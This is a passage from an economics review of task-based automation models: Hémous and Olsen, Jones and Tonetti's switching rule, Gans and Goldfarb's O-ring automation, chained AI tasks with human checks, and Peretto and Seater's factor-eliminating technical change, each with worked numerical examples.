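In the models of Acemoglu and Restrepo, Hémous and Olsen, and Nakamura and Zeira, people do new work before machines do. This assumption was reasonable for earlier machines, because an engineer usually had to design a machine for a particular task, and somebody had to be doing the task already. A general AI system may need only instructions. The delay before a machine can do new work could therefore be close to zero for office work, though it would probably be longer for physical work.

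An equation in Hémous and Olsen's appendix shows how much this delay matters. Let the number of products grow at rate g, let machines take over unautomated products at rate a, and let a fraction f of new products start out automated. The share of products that remain unautomated settles at

(1 − f) × g / (a + g)

With g at 4 percent a year, a at 10 percent and f at zero, people keep their part in 29 percent of products. If 90 percent of new products start out automated, the share falls to 3 percent. If every new product starts with people but machines take over after a year on average, the share is about 4 percent. It reaches zero only if f is exactly one or the delay is zero.

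Wages then depend on how well machines replace people. If the unautomated share goes to zero quickly enough, and machines are good but imperfect substitutes for low-skill workers (an elasticity of substitution of 4), low-skill wages grow a quarter as fast as the economy. If machines are perfect substitutes, wages stop growing, because no employer will pay a worker much more than the machine costs. If machines also keep getting cheaper, wages fall.

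The same possibility undermines the self-correction in Acemoglu and Restrepo's model. Cheap labor encourages firms to invent tasks for people only if people can do those tasks for less than machines can. Otherwise, machines do the new tasks, and inventing them creates no jobs.

In *Artificial Intelligence, Automation and Work*, Acemoglu and Restrepo (2018) call new labor-intensive tasks the more powerful force against automation. They also warn that workers may lack the skills for the new work, and that firms may automate too much. History supports them on the importance of new tasks, but their argument applies to AI only if researchers keep finding tasks that people do better than machines, or that customers want a person to do.

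### New goods can slow measured growth

If machines do take over everything, including each new product as it appears, many growth models predict explosive growth. Trammell (2026), in *GDP and prosperity across technology paths*, argues that GDP might not show it. Real GDP growth is the average growth rate of each good's output, weighted by that good's share of spending, and a valuable new good can pull that average down.

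In his example, an economy produces only food, and output grows by 5 percent a year. Then somebody invents string quartets, whose output grows by only 1 percent a year once they are established. People have as much food as they would have had anyway, plus music, so they are better off. But extra food is worth less and less to them, and their spending shifts to music. GDP grows by 3 percent a year when music takes half of spending, and by 1.4 percent when it takes 90 percent.

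This is close to the Baumol effect, except that the slow good didn't exist at the start, so automating every task on today's list wouldn't prevent it. Trammell also suggests that more variety might slow growth in each good, because researchers have to divide their effort among more products and producers that learn by doing may improve slowly while making small quantities. He compares this to books, where digital copies of the *Canterbury Tales* are now practically unlimited but readers spend their money on new books.

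Trammell thinks prosperity could explode without GDP exploding, or the reverse. His argument makes GDP a poor test of how much AI has automated, but it isn't a reason to expect slow growth. Measured growth stays slow only if spending keeps moving to goods whose output grows slowly even when machines make them, and output of new goods can grow quickly. Semiconductor output, for example, has grown far faster than that of musical performances, a much older good.

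## All-or-nothing automation, and Peretto and Seater's model of eliminating labor

Besides a list of tasks, the task model needs a rule for assigning each one to people or machines. The usual rule assumes that either people or machines do the whole of a task, and that firms assign each task without regard to who does the tasks around it.

### The switching rule

In the model of Jones and Tonetti, the output of a single task is

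output of the task = ψₖ × capital + ψₗ × labor

where ψₖ and ψₗ are the amounts that one unit of capital and one unit of labor can produce. People and machines are perfect substitutes within a task, even though the tasks themselves are complements. The firm therefore gives the whole task to whichever is cheaper, and it chooses machines when

R / ψₖ ≤ w / ψₗ

This is Zeira's condition for buying a machine, where R is again the price of using capital and w is the wage. If a sorting machine costs $40 an hour and handles 20 parcels, each parcel costs $2. A worker who earns $30 an hour and sorts 12 parcels costs $2.50 a parcel, so the firm uses only machines. If the machine handled only 15 parcels an hour, each would cost about $2.67, and the firm would use only workers.

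When machines improve gradually, the firm switches when the machine's cost equals the worker's, so it saves nothing at first. Jones and Tonetti prove that such a switch adds nothing to TFP at that moment. The gain comes later, because productivity at the task now grows as fast as machines improve. If machines improve 3.6 percentage points a year faster than people, and wages and the price of capital don't change, the machine does the task at about half the worker's cost after 20 years.

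This result probably fits AI less well than it fits tractors. AI can go from being unable to do a task to doing it cheaply between one model release and the next. If a new model does a task at a tenth of a worker's cost from the first day, firms that adopt it gain immediately.

### What automation contributed after 1950

To measure the later gains, Jones and Tonetti divide productivity growth into two parts:

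TFP growth = baseline + capital share × machines' advantage

The baseline covers people getting better at tasks and every other source of growth. The advantage is how much faster machines improve than people. For US private business from 1950 to 2023, the numbers are −0.1 + 0.35 × 3.6, or about 1.2 percent a year.

They then ask what would have happened if machines had kept improving at the same pace, but firms had stopped giving them new tasks in 1950. Machine-made goods would have become so cheap that the capital share fell to nearly zero, instead of reaching 42 percent. At least 87 percent of TFP growth would have disappeared. With σ at 0.1 instead of 0.3, 57 percent would have disappeared.

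With σ at 0.5 it is 134 percent, which implies that baseline productivity would have fallen by 0.9 percent a year for seven decades. That is hard to believe. Anyone who prefers a σ of 0.5, as Korinek and colleagues do, should probably also doubt the measured rate of automation.

The AI model behind that rate scored some tasks as partly automated, such as 10 or 35 percent. Under the switching rule, a firm can't automate 35 percent of a task. Such a score could mean that the task is several smaller ones, or that only some firms have switched. Both readings are reasonable, but the first makes the result depend on how finely the AI model divided the work. The instructions also look unfinished, since those for motor vehicles refer to "the fraction of farms" that have automated a task, apparently a leftover from the agriculture version.

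The estimates depend heavily on the measured automation rate. If the true rate is half the measured one, the baseline rises to 1.1 percent a year, which is nearly all of TFP growth, and the machines' advantage falls from 3.6 points to 0.1. Jones and Tonetti also mention that Benjamin Jones and Xiaojie Liu, who inferred automation from industry data, found little growth in the productivity of manufacturing machines since 1960. The 87 percent figure is better evidence of how much growth could depend on continued automation than of how much past growth did depend on it.

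### How one task changes the value of automating another

Deciding whether to automate each task separately makes less sense when one person does several of them. *O-Ring Automation* (Gans and Goldfarb, 2026) studies work in which the qualities of the tasks multiply, so one badly done task spoils the whole product. The name refers to the rubber seal whose failure destroyed the space shuttle *Challenger*. A worker has a fixed amount of time, so automating one task leaves more for the others.

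Suppose a product needs three tasks, the quality of each equals the time spent on it, and a worker divides one unit of time equally among them. Output is 1/3 × 1/3 × 1/3, or 1/27. If a machine takes over one task at the same quality, the worker can spend half the time on each of the other two. Output becomes 1/3 × 1/2 × 1/2, or 1/12, which is 2.25 times as much. A free machine could raise output even if it did the task less than half as well as the worker.

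The size of this gain depends on quality rising in proportion to time. If quality rose with the cube root of time, the gain would be 31 percent.

There is some direct evidence that people do better when they can focus. In *Automation Enables Specialization*, researchers rotated supermarket cashiers between their usual job and one in which they only scanned purchases, without taking payment. Cashiers scanned over 10 percent faster when they only scanned. This supports the mechanism, but the gain is modest, and scanning groceries is simpler than most of the work that AI affects.

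Gans and Goldfarb also find that firms may need to automate several tasks together. In the example, output starts at 1, and a machine can do either of two tasks at quality q. Output is 6.75q with one machine and 27q² with two. If each machine costs 2.6, the firm buys none until q reaches about 0.48, when it buys both and output jumps to 6.2.

The firm is no better off at the moment it switches, because the machines cost as much as the extra output is worth. But further improvements in the machines bring large gains after the switch, whereas earlier improvements brought none.

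Partial automation can also raise workers' income, because the product becomes more valuable and the tasks left to people limit its production. Gans and Goldfarb conclude that when tasks are complements, the usual measures of a job's exposure to AI, which add up the risk to each task, overstate how much work people will lose.

Philip Trammell's *Workflows and Automation* (2026) describes how early automation can be less valuable because doing one task often makes a person better at related ones. In a programming example quoted in Marginal Revolution's *The import of cross-task productivity* (2026), a language model writes code that a person then has to debug. If the programmer used to spend four hours writing and four hours debugging, and debugging unfamiliar code takes twice as long, debugging now takes eight hours and the AI saves no time. If AI also takes over the debugging, it saves all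 eight hours.

Trammell adds that Shen and Tamkin found basically this effect in a paper. He expects still larger gains if machines also learn by doing across a wider range of tasks than any one person can cover. Automating two jobs would then have more than twice the effect of automating one.

### Chains of steps with one human check

The order of the work matters as well. Demirer, Horton and colleagues (2026), in *Chaining Tasks, Redefining Work*, divide production into steps. A person can do a step by hand or have AI do it and check the result. AI can also do several steps in a row, passing its output from each to the next, with a person checking only the last. They call this a chain. If a check takes t minutes and AI succeeds at each step with probability q, a chain of n steps takes on average

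t / qⁿ

minutes of human time, because the person has to repeat the attempt until every step succeeds.

Suppose a data scientist has to fetch data, analyze it and draft a report. Fetching takes 5 minutes by hand, checking AI's work takes 10 minutes, and AI succeeds at each step 90 percent of the time. Using AI only to fetch the data would take about 11 minutes, so doing it by hand is faster. But if AI already does the analysis and the report, that chain takes 12.3 minutes, and adding the data step raises the total to only 13.7. AI then does a step that, taken alone, a person would do faster, which contradicts the ordinary switching rule.

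The same formula shows how progress can seem slow and then fast. Suppose a job has 20 steps in a row, each taking 5 minutes by hand, and a check still takes 10 minutes.

| AI's success rate per step | Cheapest arrangement | Human time |
|---|---|---|
| 80% | Everything by hand | 100 minutes |
| 85% | Three chains | 89 minutes |
| 90% | Two chains | 57 minutes |
| 95% | One chain | 28 minutes |
| 99% | One chain | 12 minutes |

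AI saves no time until its success rate passes about 83 percent. As the rate rises from there to about 95 percent, human time falls by nearly three quarters.

This assumes that a person can judge a whole chain by checking its last step, and that checking a long chain takes no longer than checking a short one. But a report based on the wrong data can look good, so long chains probably need more checking, which would make the gains smaller and less sudden.

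To test the theory, Demirer and colleagues combined lists of each occupation's tasks with ratings of what AI could do and Anthropic's data on what people use AI for. They found that the steps AI does tend to be next to one another. Among occupations with the same share of AI-suitable steps, AI does fewer of those steps where they are scattered. For example, a lecturer can have AI prepare a whole class at once, while a tutor keeps switching between preparing material and responding to a student. AI is also more likely to do a given kind of step in occupations where it does the neighboring steps.

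Neighboring steps often need similar skills, so some clustering would appear even without chains. The comparison of similar steps across occupations is therefore the most convincing of these findings. But a GPT model supplied the order of the steps, and the data show where people use AI without measuring how much it raises output. They don't confirm the sudden changes that the theory predicts.

Scattered steps and Trammell's learning effect slow the early gains from AI, while bundles and chains speed up later ones. A forecast like Acemoglu's will be too low for later years if its average saving per task comes from early, partial automation.

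However, sudden changes inside firms don't have to cause a jump in GDP. Demirer and colleagues show that if firms differ in how they deploy AI, the whole economy can follow a smooth CES function even though each firm reorganizes in jumps. A jump in GDP would be more likely if one new AI model took many firms past their thresholds at once.

### A model in which research eliminates labor

Peretto and Seater (2013), in *Factor-eliminating technical change*, let labor's role in production shrink by degrees. The equations and results below come from the 2007 draft by Peretto and Seater; the published version keeps the central idea that research changes the exponents of a Cobb-Douglas production function. Firms can choose among many methods of making a product:

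output = A × K^a × L^(1−a)

The exponent a measures how much a method relies on capital. At zero, people work with their bare hands, and at one, production needs no labor. General productivity, A, stays constant, so it can't be a source of growth. Firms do research to raise h, the highest a they know how to use.

Peretto and Seater intend their model to fill a gap in Zeira's models, in which firms pay for machines but nobody has to pay to invent them.

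A more capital-intensive method raises output per worker only if there is enough capital. With A = 1 and 16 units of capital per worker, raising a from 1/2 to 3/4 doubles output per worker from 4 to 8. With a quarter of a unit per worker, the same change lowers it from 0.5 to about 0.35. More capital therefore increases the return to research, which in turn makes it worthwhile to build more capital.

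Firms use only the most and least capital-intensive methods, a result that Peretto and Seater take from Hernando Zuleta. Suppose a firm has 100 workers and 100 units of capital, with A = 1 and h = 1/2. If everyone uses the most capital-intensive method, output is √(100 × 100) = 100, the same as if everyone worked by hand. But if 25 workers use all the capital, they produce 50, and the other 75 produce 75 by hand, for a total of 125. Methods in between produce less than a mix of the two extremes because output per worker rises faster and faster as a increases.

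If the firm had 4 or more units of capital per worker, it would stop the handwork and put everyone on the advanced method. Until then, total output is

output = A × (L + m × K), where m = h × (1−h)^((1−h)/h)

The number m rises from zero to one as h does. It is 0.25 when h is 1/2 and 0.47 when h is 3/4. Each new unit of capital adds the same amount to output, however much capital already exists, because the firm can move people from handwork to the new machines. A model that allows gradual automation thus ends up divided between handwork and production that uses less and less labor.

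### Perpetual growth or stagnation

Households save a fixed fraction of income, s, and firms invest it in capital or research, whichever pays more. If saving is high enough, research continues until h reaches one and output is A × (L + K). Capital and output then grow in the long run at a rate of

sA − δ

where δ is the rate at which capital wears out. With A = 0.4 and δ = 5 percent, a saving rate of 25 percent gives long-run growth of 5 percent a year. A saving rate of 10 percent can't keep up with wear, and growth stops at 4 units of capital per worker.

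The economy can also stop growing before h reaches one. This happens if replacing worn-out capital uses up all saving and research earns a lower return than capital, so nobody funds research.

Peretto and Seater conclude that society can always choose a saving rate high enough for perpetual growth. (Their proof uses rates so high that they violate another condition in the draft's appendix, but under its other assumptions lower rates also work, as long as sA is greater than δ.)

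### Whether the model can forecast AI

The model's main weakness is its elasticity of substitution, which is one for each method and infinite for a firm that combines handwork with the advanced method. The model therefore has no weak links, which matters even if machines never do everything. If h stops at 0.9 and sA is twice δ, output per worker still ends up 512 times what people produce by hand. In the weak-link model with σ = 0.5, unlimited output from tasks that account for 90 percent of costs raises total output only tenfold. The two calculations have different starting points, but they show how much the results depend on the elasticity, which most estimates put below one.

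Peretto and Seater argue that past data could mislead an economist who assumed fixed exponents. The economist would conclude that growth must stop, even in an economy on its way to eliminating labor. This is a fair warning about extrapolating from the past, but it gives no reason to expect the exponent on capital to reach one.

The model can't predict when production will stop needing labor either. In the draft, each unit of output spent on research raises h by one, so going from handwork to labor-free production takes one unit in total, however large the economy is. An economy that produces 100 units a year and saves 20 percent could fund that in under three weeks. Peretto and Seater chose this rule for simplicity, and argue that making research harder near the end would slow the process without changing the outcome.

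The list of products is also fixed, so nothing creates new work for people, as new products do in Hémous and Olsen's model. Workers displaced by machines go back to making the same products by hand. As long as some people work by hand, the wage stays at a fixed fraction of what a person can make by hand. Output could grow a hundredfold without raising that wage, and labor's share of income would shrink toward zero.

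"Labor" in this model means unskilled work, and could also stand for land or anything else that people can't produce more of, while skills count as capital. Peretto and Seater cite evidence that unskilled labor's share of US income had fallen to 6 percent by the mid-1990s, and that land's share in England fell from about 25 percent in 1600 to about 0.1 percent in 2000. Both declines fit the model, but rising education and the shrinking of agriculture could also explain them. The definition is a serious problem for forecasting AI, because AI can replace skilled workers, and the model can't distinguish those workers from the machines that replace them.
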